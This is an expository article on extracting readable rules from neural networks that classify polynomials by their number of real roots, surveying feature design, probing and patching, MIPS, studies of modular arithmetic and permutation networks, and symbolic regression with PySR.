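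A small mistake in computing a Sturm sequence can produce the wrong root count. For example, a program that left out the sign reversals would find the leading signs + + − − + + for x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x. These signs change twice at plus infinity, which would mean one real root instead of five. Nothing in the paper indicates that this mistake occurred. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub state that their code is in a GitHub repository but give no address for it, so the cause remains unknown.

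The study concludes that only critical-point features help trees much. This fairly describes the columns it used, but the Sturm tree's low score is weak evidence about Sturm sequences as a source of features, because with correct columns that tree would have been the best in the study.

### How good can a feature be?

A feature is sufficient if inputs with the same value of the feature always have the same answer. Crit8 is not sufficient, because it equals 1 for both x⁵ − 5x + 3, which has three real roots, and x⁵ − (25/6)x³ + (15/2)x, which has one. No tree that uses Crit8 alone can classify both correctly, however many splits it has. In Quinlan's terms, Crit8 is an inadequate attribute by itself.

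A feature can also be nearly sufficient, so that a rule based on it is right in most cases, as with the sign of D. Bernal and colleagues define the boundary of interest as where the number of real solutions changes. When a quintic crosses that boundary at an ordinary point, two real roots meet and become a non-real pair, or the reverse, and D changes sign. Going from five real roots to one takes two crossings, so D is positive in both of those classes and negative when there are three real roots.

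The rule "three real roots if D is negative, otherwise one" would be correct for about 99.7% of Zhao's random quintics. But it would misclassify all 29 quintics with five real roots, so its balanced accuracy would be only 66.7%.

Other features are only correlated with the answer. Six columns in the study come from Descartes' rule of signs, which uses the signs of a polynomial's coefficients to bound the number of positive and negative roots. The coefficients of x⁵ − 5x + 5 and x⁵ − 5x + 3 have the same signs, but the first polynomial has one real root and the second has three.

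One of the Newton-sum columns also gives partial information. It estimates the variance of the roots as s₂/5 − (s₁/5)², which equals 2(2p² − 5q)/25, a positive multiple of L3. Five different real numbers have a positive variance, so a negative value rules out five real roots, but a positive value is possible with five real roots or with fewer. The value is 2 for x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x, which has five real roots, and about 1.67 for x⁵ − (25/6)x³ + (15/2)x, which has one.

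| Column | What it tells about the number of real roots |
|---|---|
| Sign changes at critical points, with both ends | always the exact number |
| Sign changes at plus infinity in the Sturm sequence | the exact number if all six terms are present |
| Crit8 | the exact number unless Crit8 is 1 |
| Sign of D | whether there are three |
| Estimated variance of the roots | not five, if it is negative |

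A tree's thresholds don't show whether the feature it uses gives an exact rule. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub point out that the learned thresholds for Crit8, 0.5 and 1.5, match the mathematical intuition behind the feature. But Crit8 is always a whole number, and tree-building programs usually place a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values, so any useful threshold would end in .5. The exact tree based on the Sturm sequence has the same two thresholds as the inexact rule based on Crit8.

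Even a perfect test score doesn't prove that a feature is sufficient. Trees given the ratio b²/ac scored 100% on quadratics, yet this ratio is 0 for both x² + 1, which has no real roots, and x² − 1, which has two. The ratio fails only when b is exactly zero, so a test on random coefficients will almost never include such a case. The discriminant, b² − 4ac, distinguishes the two quadratics, since it is −4 for the first and 4 for the second.

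If a rule makes no errors on 8,000 random cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.04% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out the remaining errors takes a proof, but a search for counterexamples can quickly show that a feature falls short. For Crit8, it would be enough to group the quintics by their Crit8 value and look for a group that contains more than one class. It would also help to include special cases that random sampling tends to miss, such as polynomials with several zero coefficients.

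### How much of the rule is inside the feature?

The published rule looks short because most of the calculation, including solving a quartic equation, happens before the tree receives its input. If Crit8 included the two end signs, it would give the number of real roots, and a tree could classify every quintic by checking whether that number is above 2 and whether it is above 4. Nobody would credit that tree with discovering how to count roots, and Crit8 lacks only those two signs. Crit8 also relies on the same kind of calculation as the labels, since Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub found the roots of each quintic numerically to label it and the roots of its derivative to compute the feature.

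The Sturm column also contains an algorithm, repeated polynomial division. Writing out the result in terms of the coefficients avoids the algorithm but makes the rule much longer. L3 has two terms, L2 has seven, L1 has 27 and D has 59, which makes 95 in total. The discriminant of a quadratic has two terms, so a person can read that whole rule, including the definition of its feature, at a glance.

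Sturm's method is still a reasonable answer. A few lines are enough to explain it to someone who knows how to divide polynomials, and it works for polynomials of any degree, whereas the 95 terms apply only to quintics. But a fair measure of a rule's length includes the definitions of its features as well as the tests in the tree. By that measure, nearly all of the quintic rule came from the people who defined Crit8, and the tree added two numbers, one of which should have been 2.5.

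## Is the feature already inside the network, and can it be read out?

Most rule-extraction methods compare a network's inputs with its outputs, or rewrite its weights as conditions on the input columns. Both approaches could miss a useful quantity that the network computes in its hidden layers. If a hidden layer held something close to the discriminant, b² − 4ac, researchers would only have to find it there rather than supply it by hand.

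Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub did not look inside their polynomial networks, so the question is open for those. But researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability have looked inside many other small networks. They try to work out the steps of a network's calculation from its weights and its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model, usually a weighted sum, that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To probe a quadratic classifier for the discriminant, b² − 4ac, a researcher would run the classifier on a few thousand quadratics and record the outputs of its hidden units. The researcher would then fit a weighted sum of those outputs to the discriminant and test the fit on new quadratics.

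An accurate probe shows that the quantity can be computed from the activations in one simple step. It doesn't show that the network ever takes that step, and the fitting may have done much of the work. For example, suppose that four hidden units compute ReLU(b), ReLU(b − 0.5), ReLU(b − 1) and ReLU(b − 1.5). None of them squares anything. Yet for b between 0 and 2, the sum

0.5 × ReLU(b) + ReLU(b − 0.5) + ReLU(b − 1) + ReLU(b − 1.5)

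is never more than 0.0625 away from b². At b = 1.2 it gives 1.5, and b² is 1.44. A probe would find these weights whether or not the network had any use for b². Researchers can guard against this by fitting the same probe to an untrained network of the same design, and counting only the improvement.

A failed probe also proves little. The network may hold the quantity in a form that no weighted sum recovers, or it may use a different quantity that serves the same purpose, such as the cube of the discriminant, which has the same sign as the discriminant.

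Interventions test whether the network uses what a probe has found. The simplest is ablation, which means removing some activations (by setting them to zero, for example) and measuring how much accuracy falls. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. A researcher might run the classifier on x² − 4x + 3, which has real roots, then on x² − 4x + 5, which has none, and replace some activations in the second run with those from the first. If the answer changes to "real", those activations affect the answer.

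A patching result is stronger evidence when the patch is small. Replacing an entire hidden layer always transfers the answer, because everything later in the network depends on that layer. Patching only the combination of activations that a probe picked out is a much more specific test. Even then, a successful patch shows that the combination affects the answer for these inputs, but it is still an interpretation to say that the combination represents the discriminant.

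### Recovering a tree with probes

Boix-Adserà proved that, under certain conditions, probes can recover the complete rule from a network that has learned a decision tree over yes-or-no inputs. His theorem concerns the tree's intermediate steps, which are statements that each describe a path down from the top of the tree. If a tree tests A first, and then tests B when A is true, the steps are "A", "not A", "A and B" and "A and not B".

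The theorem assumes that the network has the linear representation property for these statements. Write φ(x) for the list of all the network's activations on input x, and g(x) for a statement's value, 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. For every statement there must be a fixed list of weights w, with a total size of at most τ, such that

w · φ(x) = g(x) for every input x

Each step of the tree has a perfect probe whose weights are not too large. The algorithm isn't given the tree, so it has to find which statements to probe for.

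1. It lists every statement with one condition. With 100 inputs there are 200, since each input can be true or false.
2. It fits a probe for each statement and keeps those that the activations represent well.
3. It extends each surviving statement by one condition on another input and probes again. It repeats this until it reaches the depth of the tree.
4. For each statement on the final list, it estimates how often the network answers "yes" or "no" when the statement is true.
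5. It assembles the best tree that uses only listed statements. It does this by dynamic programming, which builds the best large trees out of the best small ones.

Boix-Adserà proves that the list doesn't grow out of control in step 3. Only a limited number of AND statements of a given length can have accurate probes with small weights, and the limit doesn't depend on the number of inputs. When all inputs are equally likely, the running time is therefore polynomial in the number of inputs, the size of the tree, the number of activations and the sizes of the weights and activations. For other distributions, the running time also grows as 2ʳ, where r is the depth of the tree.

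Boix-Adserà's search algorithm avoids the trouble that greedy programs have with rules such as "xy is above zero", where every first test has zero gain. It ignores gain and keeps the statement "x is positive" because the network's activations represent it, even though the statement has no predictive value by itself.

The advantage over black-box methods is harder to judge. For uniformly random inputs, the best earlier algorithm that only queries the network takes time proportional to about d² × s^(log log s), where d is the number of inputs and s is the size of the tree. This is already close to polynomial, because log log s grows extremely slowly. Without an assumption about the inputs, the query-only problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no polynomial-time algorithm for it. If the network's answer depends on only a few of the inputs, queries alone can quickly identify those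 inputs and the full rule.

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on random trees with 100 inputs, five at each depth from two to five. He trained a deep network on each tree, using 100,000 examples for depths two to four and a million for depth five. In practice, his program kept a fixed number of the best-probing statements in each round. The table gives the share of inputs on which the recovered tree was correct, from the worst of the five trees to the best.

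| Depth | Possible AND statements | Keeping 10 per round | Keeping 200 per round | Share of statements probed when keeping 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,001 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1.3 million | 87–100% | 100% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 64 million | 74–88% | 100% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 2.5 billion | 69–81% | 94–100% | 0.005% |

Keeping 1,000 per round at depth five raised the worst result to 97% and still required probes for only about one statement in 4,600. The networks' activations evidently represented the steps of the tree well enough to guide a search. But a small tree had generated the training data, so the search had a small tree to find.

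Boix-Adserà says that networks also learn functions that no small tree can express. The quadratic rule is one of them if the columns are thresholds on b and c, because a tree needs many boxes to follow its curved boundary. The theorem guarantees a tree no larger than the one the network computes, and that tree can only test the columns people defined. He suggests using the same two phases for other kinds of rule, first finding the features a network represents and then building a model from them. For the discriminant, that would mean probing for products of coefficients instead of AND statements, and someone would have to decide to include those products.

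### From hidden states to a Python program

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) fully automates turning a trained network into a written program. Its system, MIPS, works with recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next as memory. MIPS tries to work out what information the hidden state contains.

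1. It searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs the task with 100% accuracy.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form. Many different sets of weights produce identical behaviour, and training picks one more or less at random. MIPS transforms the hidden state so that its parts interact as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It collects the hidden states from many runs and looks for structure. If they form 2, 4 or 8 tight clusters, it treats each cluster as a combination of one, two or three bits. If they lie on a regular grid, it treats each point as a set of whole numbers.
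4. It now has tables that give the next state and the output for each state and input. It looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce them, using logical operations for bits and arithmetic for whole numbers.
5. It inserts the formulas into a Python program with a loop.

Michaud and colleagues illustrate the third step with hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value can be written as 1.5 × n + 0.2, where n is an integer. The network is in effect storing the values of n, which are 1, 2, 4 and 5.

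For the task of adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. In the program it produced, the new digit is the exclusive or of the carry and the two input digits, and the new carry is 1 if those three add up to more than 1. This is how people add in columns, working from the right.

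| Column | Digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is binary 100, which is 4. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification program to prove that the extracted code adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no amount of testing the network could have shown.

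The second step makes the program much easier to read. One task was to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplification, MIPS produced a correct program with lines such as "next_a = −b + c + 190" and an output of −d + 483. After the simplification, the five variables held the last five numbers, and the output was a + b + c + d + e. The two programs compute the same thing, so whether the quantities were readable depended on how one chose to describe the hidden state.

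MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time of the comparison in January 2024, solved 30 from lists of examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures were failures of extraction, not of learning.

| Type of task | Solved by MIPS | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
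| Running total, or sum of the last few numbers | all seven | |
| Recalling a number from up to five steps back | all six | |
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | base 2 | bases 3 to 7 |
| Running total modulo m | m = 3 | m = 4 to 8 |
| Whether the last few bits contain an odd number of 1s | last 2 or 3 bits | last 4 bits |
| Largest or smallest number so far | | both |
| Most frequent number so far | | all three |

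Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures. In some networks, the hidden states almost formed a grid, but noise made a few table entries wrong, so the search for a formula failed, even though a person could see the intended formula in the table. Other networks, including those trained to find the most frequent number, stored information as continuous quantities, so there were no clusters to label. They expected better training and support for continuous variables to help with many of these cases.

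The second reason matters most for polynomials. A network that takes b and c as real numbers has no finite list of states, so this version of MIPS would have nothing to turn into a table, even though its formulas can include multiplication. MIPS recovers a carry without being given a definition of one. But people supplied the list of operations and the assumption that memory consists of bits or whole numbers, and MIPS succeeded only where both suited the network.

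### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The inputs were 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in them indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network first memorised the 30% of pairs it was trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

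Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It does so with the identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For example, on a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. The cosine and sine of 270° are 0 and −1, and those of 150° are −0.866 and 0.5.

cos(A + B) = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

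sin(A + B) = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock, and 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. For a candidate at angle C, it can compute this score as 0.5 cos C + 0.866 sin C, a weighted sum of two numbers it already has.

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
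|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | −1 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, the candidates next to the right answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network widens this gap by using five circles at once, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 in total and its neighbours about −2.

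The evidence for this account is strong. The matrix that converts the last hidden units into scores consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of its size left over. Weighted sums of the hidden units match the cosine and sine of the summed angle, accounting for 93% to 98% of the variation. Removing the five frequencies made the network perform no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

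Here the network built useful quantities that nobody had given it. The weights had no obvious pattern in their original units, but the quantities became visible when Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves.

Modular multiplication shows how much that choice matters. Networks learn it too, but when researchers applied the same transform, they found every frequency in the weights, so the method seemed different and less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the transform, which suits addition but not multiplication. With a transform designed for multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and they show that the network multiplies by adding logarithms.

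For example, modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every nonzero number has a discrete logarithm from 1 to 6, which is the power of 3 that produces it. To multiply 4 by 5, add their logarithms, 4 and 5, to get 9. Logarithms here repeat every six steps, so 9 is equivalent to 3, and the third power of 3 is 6. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. The discrete logarithm plays the same role here as the discriminant did for the decision tree. Anyone could analyse the weights, but they formed a simple pattern only after somebody thought to express them in terms of discrete logarithms.

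Reusing a good hypothesis is easier than finding one. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies the analysis of Nanda and colleagues to a different kind of network, a diffusion model that takes images of numbers and generates an image of their sum. It reports the same trigonometric identities.

### A new algorithm for an old map

People already knew how to add modulo 113, so a harder test is whether reading a network can produce mathematics they didn't know. Huang, Jackson and Lee (2025) attempted this in *From Black Box to Bijection* with the zeta map, a known rule that turns one Dyck path into another. A Dyck path is a list with equal numbers of 1s and 0s in which, reading from the left, the 0s never outnumber the 1s. The zeta map matters because it explains why two different formulas for the q,t-Catalan numbers, a family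 of polynomials, agree.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on pairs of paths and reduced the design to one layer and one attention head on each side. Attention sets how much each input position influences the next output symbol. The smallest network still had 339,716 weights, and it learned the map on all 742,900 paths that have thirteen 1s, with perfect or near-perfect accuracy.

The attention weights had three regular patterns. At the start, the network gave most weight to the positions with the highest level, where the level is the number of 1s so far minus the number of 0s. It gave no weight to positions containing a 1. As the output grew, the weight often moved from one 0 to the 0 immediately after it.

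Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026), in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the second pattern by blocking attention to every 1, which lowered accuracy by only 1.5%. They also trained probes to predict each position's level from the activations, and the probes were 84% accurate. That is well above chance but less impressive than it sounds, because the level is partly predictable from the position alone. For paths of this length, always guessing the most common level at each position would be right about 56% of the time.

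They used these clues to devise a procedure called the scaffolding map. It places two "agents" at each peak, where a 1 is followed by a 0. One agent moves right along the 0s and the other moves left along the 1s. The procedure works down from the highest level, and at each level it writes down the symbols at the agents' positions and at any peaks on that level, from right to left. It does the following for the path 110100, whose levels are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0.

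| Level | Positions, right to left | Symbols written |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2 (both peaks) | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |

The output is 110010. Huang and colleagues proved that the scaffolding map always gives the same result as the zeta map, except that the output path is read backwards with 1s and 0s exchanged. The 2025 paper stated the theorem, and the 2026 paper proved it. The theorem covers paths of every length, although the network was trained on paths of only one length.

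The scaffolding map is a new description of a known map, and it is closely related to existing descriptions. The agents reach each position exactly when the procedure is at that position's level, so the output amounts to reading the path level by level from the top. Mathematicians already had algorithms called sweep maps that read paths level by level. The 2025 paper acknowledges the resemblance and gives the use of symmetry around the peaks as the main difference.

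The theorem also does not describe the network. The scaffolding map visits the 1s, which the network makes almost no use of, and Huang and colleagues describe the network as following a "fuzzy" version of the map. They aimed for accuracy instead of fidelity, in the terms Zhou used for extracted rules. This was the right choice for mathematics, because the proof holds whether or not they read the network correctly.

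The network received only 1s and 0s as input, with no human-made features. But levels were already part of the sweep maps, so Huang and colleagues knew what to probe for. The agents that move right along the 0s follow the third attention pattern, but those that move left along the 1s match none of the attention patterns, because the network gave the 1s no weight. Huang and colleagues did the interpretation by hand and list automating it as future work.

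### Two readings of the same network

A proof settles whether an algorithm is right. Without one, people can study the same network and disagree about what it does, as happened with networks trained to combine permutations. A permutation is a reordering of a set of items. Five items have 120 permutations, and applying any two in sequence gives one of the same 120. The network receives two permutations and has to output the result.

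Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents permutations as matrices, or grids of numbers. Multiplying the matrices for two permutations gives the matrix for their combination. On their account, the network multiplies the two input matrices, multiplies the product by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix, and scores the candidate by the trace of the result, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. With the simplest such matrices, the trace is the number of items that the true result and the candidate put in the same place, which is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other.

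Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same design in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no matrix multiplication. In their account, each hidden unit checks one fact, such as whether the combined permutation moves the item in place 5 to place 1. This happens if the first permutation moves that item to the place from which the second permutation moves an item to place 1. The unit adds one number for each permutation, and these numbers cancel exactly when the two places match.

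| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if the first permutation moves the item here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number if the second permutation moves this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If both permutations involve place 2, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. If the first permutation moves the item to place 4 instead, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, which rules the fact out. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pair of places, fully identify a permutation. A set of permutations that share such a fact is called a coset, and some units used more complicated cosets.

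Both accounts fit much of the evidence. Counting the facts that the true result shares with a candidate gives the same number as the trace, so a network that only checks facts produces scores that look as if they came from matrices. Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits their own account equally well, and report that they could not reproduce the rest.

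They then tested predictions on which the two accounts differ. A ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so a single unit outputs zero for both a negative total and a match, and the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed. If so, replacing every ReLU with the absolute value should improve the network, even though it wasn't trained that way. With this change, the average loss, a measure of error, fell from about 2 millionths to less than 1 trillionth. The matrix account doesn't predict this improvement. Reversing the signs of both permutations' numbers left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one permutation's signs reduced it to zero.

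These interventions make the coset account the better supported of the two, though the point-by-point comparison comes from one side of the dispute. Stander and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. They found the work difficult even with a tiny network, a complete list of inputs and two centuries of mathematics about permutations to draw on.

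One difficulty is that networks trained on the same task may learn different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that even for modular addition, transformers used a few frequencies while simpler networks used all of them, and that changing the training settings produced different mechanisms. It proposes a more abstract algorithm that would cover these variants.

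Both accounts came from people recognising familiar mathematics. Chughtai and colleagues thank two people for a conversation at a party that started the project and for seeing the connection to representation theory, the study of such matrices. Stander and colleagues had noticed the same connection in the weights, and they arrived at cosets after a histogram showed one unit's values bunching at a few points, which matched a structure they recognised. Once they had this idea, they could have a computer try all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five items on every unit. Over 99% of the units fitted one of the subgroups to some degree.

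### Naming the features first

Feature-Guided Analysis starts with features that people choose and label in example images, then looks for rules that link those features to hidden units. It records the network's activations on the labelled images and trains a decision tree to predict from them whether a feature is present. Each path that ends in a leaf with only one kind of example becomes a rule, such as "if unit 15 is at most 0.68 and unit 9 is at most 0.34, the feature is present".

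In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) repeated the original study on new data, because its code and networks were not available. The original study used a network that follows the centre line of a runway and one that detects objects on roads. Formica, Gregis and colleagues used handwritten digits and microscope images of three types of lymphoma. For each feature, they kept the rule that covered the most training examples. Precision is the share of images satisfying the rule that also have the feature, and recall is the share of images with the feature that also satisfy the rule.

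| Average over features | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |
| Runway (original study) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| Road objects (original study) | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |

The rules in the replication were almost always right when they applied, but they missed about half the cases. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) joined up to ten rules for each feature with "or". This raised recall by about 26 percentage points on digits and 31 on lymphoma and lowered precision by less than one point, but it made the descriptions several times longer.

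The high precision is less informative than it looks. The rule for "digit 1" first requires the network's own total for the answer "1" to exceed 4.34, and several other digit rules start the same way, so these rules mostly restate the network's answer. For the lymphoma images, Formica and colleagues kept only the patches that a published network had classified with a score above 95%, so the cases were easy.

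A good rule also doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because the method will find a rule for nearly any label people give it. The rule for one named feature, "circle" (the digits 0, 6, 8 and 9), had 52 conditions and a recall of 30%. Formica and colleagues also tried all 375 sets of two to four digits on a better network. "Circle" reached 71%, but the pair 1 and 2, which have no obvious shape in common, reached 95%.

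To read a feature out of a network, people still have to name it and label examples, as they would for an input column. The only difference is that the rule's conditions refer to hidden units instead of pixels. This can help an engineer check whether a network distinguishes a shadow from a runway marking, but it can't reveal a feature that nobody has named.

### What people still had to supply

In the other cases, people did stop supplying the feature as an input and supplied an idea about how to read the network.

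| Case | Input to the network | Idea that made it readable |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | yes-or-no columns | the steps are AND statements |
| MIPS | bits or whole numbers | the memory holds bits or whole numbers |
| Modular addition | a symbol for each number | sines and cosines |
| Modular multiplication | a symbol for each number | discrete logarithms |
| Zeta map | 1s and 0s | levels and peaks |
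| Permutations | a symbol for each permutation | matrices or cosets |

An idea of this kind can be much less specific than an input feature. A decision tree for quadratics needs a column containing b² − 4ac or something equivalent. Boix-Adserà only had to say that the steps were AND statements, and his program then found the right ones among billions. Stander and colleagues had to think of cosets, but not of which coset each unit used. So a person who can read the network may only need to name the family a quantity belongs to, rather than the quantity itself, as long as the family is small enough to search or the activations can guide the search. Researchers have also begun to compare the rules that language-model agents write with and without this kind of internal evidence.

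The same approach could be used to test the quintic network that scored 84.3% from raw coefficients. One could probe its hidden layers for the values of the polynomial at its critical points, or for the discriminant D, and fit the same probes to an untrained copy. If the probes did clearly better on the trained network, one could patch the corresponding activations from x⁵ − 5x + 3, which has three real roots, into a run on x⁵ − 5x + 5, which has one, and see whether the output changed. A positive result would mean that the network had learned a version of the feature without being given it. But each probe needs a target, and these targets come from mathematicians who already knew how to count the roots.

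## Can a search over formulas find the feature instead?

A program can look for b² − 4ac even if nobody supplies it. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data, and MIPS used a small search of this kind to turn its tables into code. The user provides the input columns and a list of operators, such as +, − and ×, and the program tries combinations. It can multiply columns, so it can express the discriminant, which none of the rule-extraction methods could. Cranmer (2023) points out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* that scientists have long done this by hand. Kepler found his third law, that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's radius, by looking for patterns in thirty years of observations.

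### How the search works

Most symbolic regression programs store each formula as an expression tree. The leaves are columns and constants, and every other node applies an operator to the nodes below it. In the tree for b² − 4ac, the top node subtracts. One branch below it multiplies b by b, and the other multiplies 4 by the product of a and c. The tree has nine nodes, five of them leaves.

PySR, Cranmer's open-source program, evolves a large collection of such trees.

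1. It creates 40 populations of 1,000 random formulas, each with three nodes.
2. It draws a few formulas from a population and usually picks the one with the best score.
3. It changes a copy of that formula. A mutation alters one part, for example by turning + into − or c into a. A crossover exchanges branches between two formulas.
4. It puts the new formula in place of the oldest one in the population. Removing the oldest instead of the worst helps to stop the population from settling on one kind of formula too early.
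5. After many such changes, it simplifies the formulas and adjusts their constants to reduce the error.
6. It copies some good formulas between populations and starts again from step 2.

PySR simplifies formulas only occasionally because a useless formula can lead to a useful one. For example, x × x − x × x is always zero, but changing one x to y gives x × x − x × y.

### One search for the discriminant

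The table below shows an invented series of changes that leads to the discriminant. Each formula predicts "real" when its value is zero or more. The percentages assume that a, b and c are spread evenly between −10 and 10, in which case 62.7% of quadratics have real roots.

| Change | Formula | Nodes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting formula | b × b | 3 | 62.7% |
| Mutation adds "− c" | b × b − c | 5 | 62.6% |
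| Crossover replaces c with a × c | b × b − a × c | 7 | 84.9% |
| Mutation adds a constant, and PySR adjusts it to 4 | b × b − 4 × a × c | 9 | 100% |

The second formula is slightly worse than the first, so a search that accepted only improvements would never reach the third. PySR sometimes accepts a worse formula, and does so more readily in some phases of the search than in others.

The five-node formula 6.25 − a × c could also lead the search away from the feature. It is right for 91.9% of these quadratics, so it is both shorter and more accurate than b × b − a × c. But its accuracy depends on the range of the coefficients. If they were ten times as large, it would be right for only 87.5%.

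Whether the search picks the discriminant depends on how it weighs error against length. A common method is to add a fixed penalty for each node to the error and pick the formula with the lowest score. With a penalty of 0.01 per node, the discriminant scores 0 + 0.09 = 0.09 and the rival scores 0.081 + 0.05 = 0.131, so the search picks the discriminant. With a penalty of 0.03, the scores are 0.27 and 0.231, so it picks the rival.

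PySR raises the error score of formulas whose length is already common in the population, rather than relying on one fixed penalty. This keeps both short and long formulas in the search. At the end, it lists the most accurate formula it found at each length. A user who saw the accuracy jump to 100% at a length of nine nodes would have good reason to choose the discriminant.

### Why longer formulas are hard to find

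The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. Suppose each formula is a tree whose operators are +, − and ×, and each leaf is one of three columns or a constant whose value the program fits later. A formula with k operators has k + 1 leaves, so there are 3ᵏ × 4ᵏ⁺¹ ways to fill each tree shape.

| Nodes | Operators | Possible formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 48 |
| 5 | 2 | 1,152 |
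| 7 | 3 | 34,560 |
| 9 | 4 | 1.2 million |
| 13 | 6 | 1.6 billion |
| 29 | 14 | about 1.4 × 10²² |

These totals count a × c and c × a separately. A computer could try all 1.2 million formulas with nine nodes, and 36 of them equal b² − 4ac once the constant is right.

Cubics are much harder. The discriminant of x³ + Ax² + Bx + C is

A²B² − 4B³ − 4A³C + 18ABC − 27C²

Even a factored version of this formula has 29 nodes. Trying every formula of that length, at a billion per second, would take more than 400,000 years. An evolutionary search has to test far fewer, which works only if partly correct formulas score better than most others.

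The search also has a theoretical limit. Virgolin and Pissis (2022) showed in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that a fast method for every symbolic regression problem would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Their proof starts from one of these, the problem of deciding whether numbers from a list can add up to a given total, with repeats allowed. For example, 6, 10 and 15 can make 31 but not 29.

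To turn this into symbolic regression, Virgolin and Pissis use a single row of data with 6, 10 and 15 as the columns and 29 as the answer, and allow only addition. A formula with no error exists exactly when some sum of the column values equals 29. This is easy to check for three small numbers, but no known method is fast for every long list of large ones. They also show that allowing constants doesn't make the problem easier, because adding a second row of zeros forces any added constant to be zero.

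The result means that if P and NP are different, as is widely believed in computer science, no program can guarantee the best formula for every dataset in a reasonable time. It doesn't show that any particular formula is hard to find. The hard cases in the proof come from large numbers in one row of data, so they do little to explain why a program might miss a discriminant. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) gives another proof, intended to cover more complex expressions such as sin(x² + 2x³).

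In practice, PySR often succeeds. Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, gave it 255 data points for each of 144 known formulas, and it recovered slightly more than 45% of the formulas. They counted a formula as recovered only if algebra showed that PySR's result matched it, apart from an added or multiplied constant.

They also tested transformers trained in advance to write a formula directly from data. One, NeSymReS, recovered 31% of the formulas when the data came from the range it was trained on, and fewer otherwise. Another, E2E, had the best numerical accuracy of the transformers but recovered almost none of the formulas.

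### The polynomial study's results

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub ran PySR on raw coefficients for polynomials of degrees two to five.

| | PySR | Network on raw coefficients | What PySR found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 97.3% | 99.3% | the exact discriminant rule in two of five trials |
| Cubic | 94.4% | 98.5% | an accurate but complex formula |
| Quartic | 47.3% | 95.4–97.5% | a simple linear formula |
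| Quintic | 53.5% | 84.3% | complex formulas with no readable rule |

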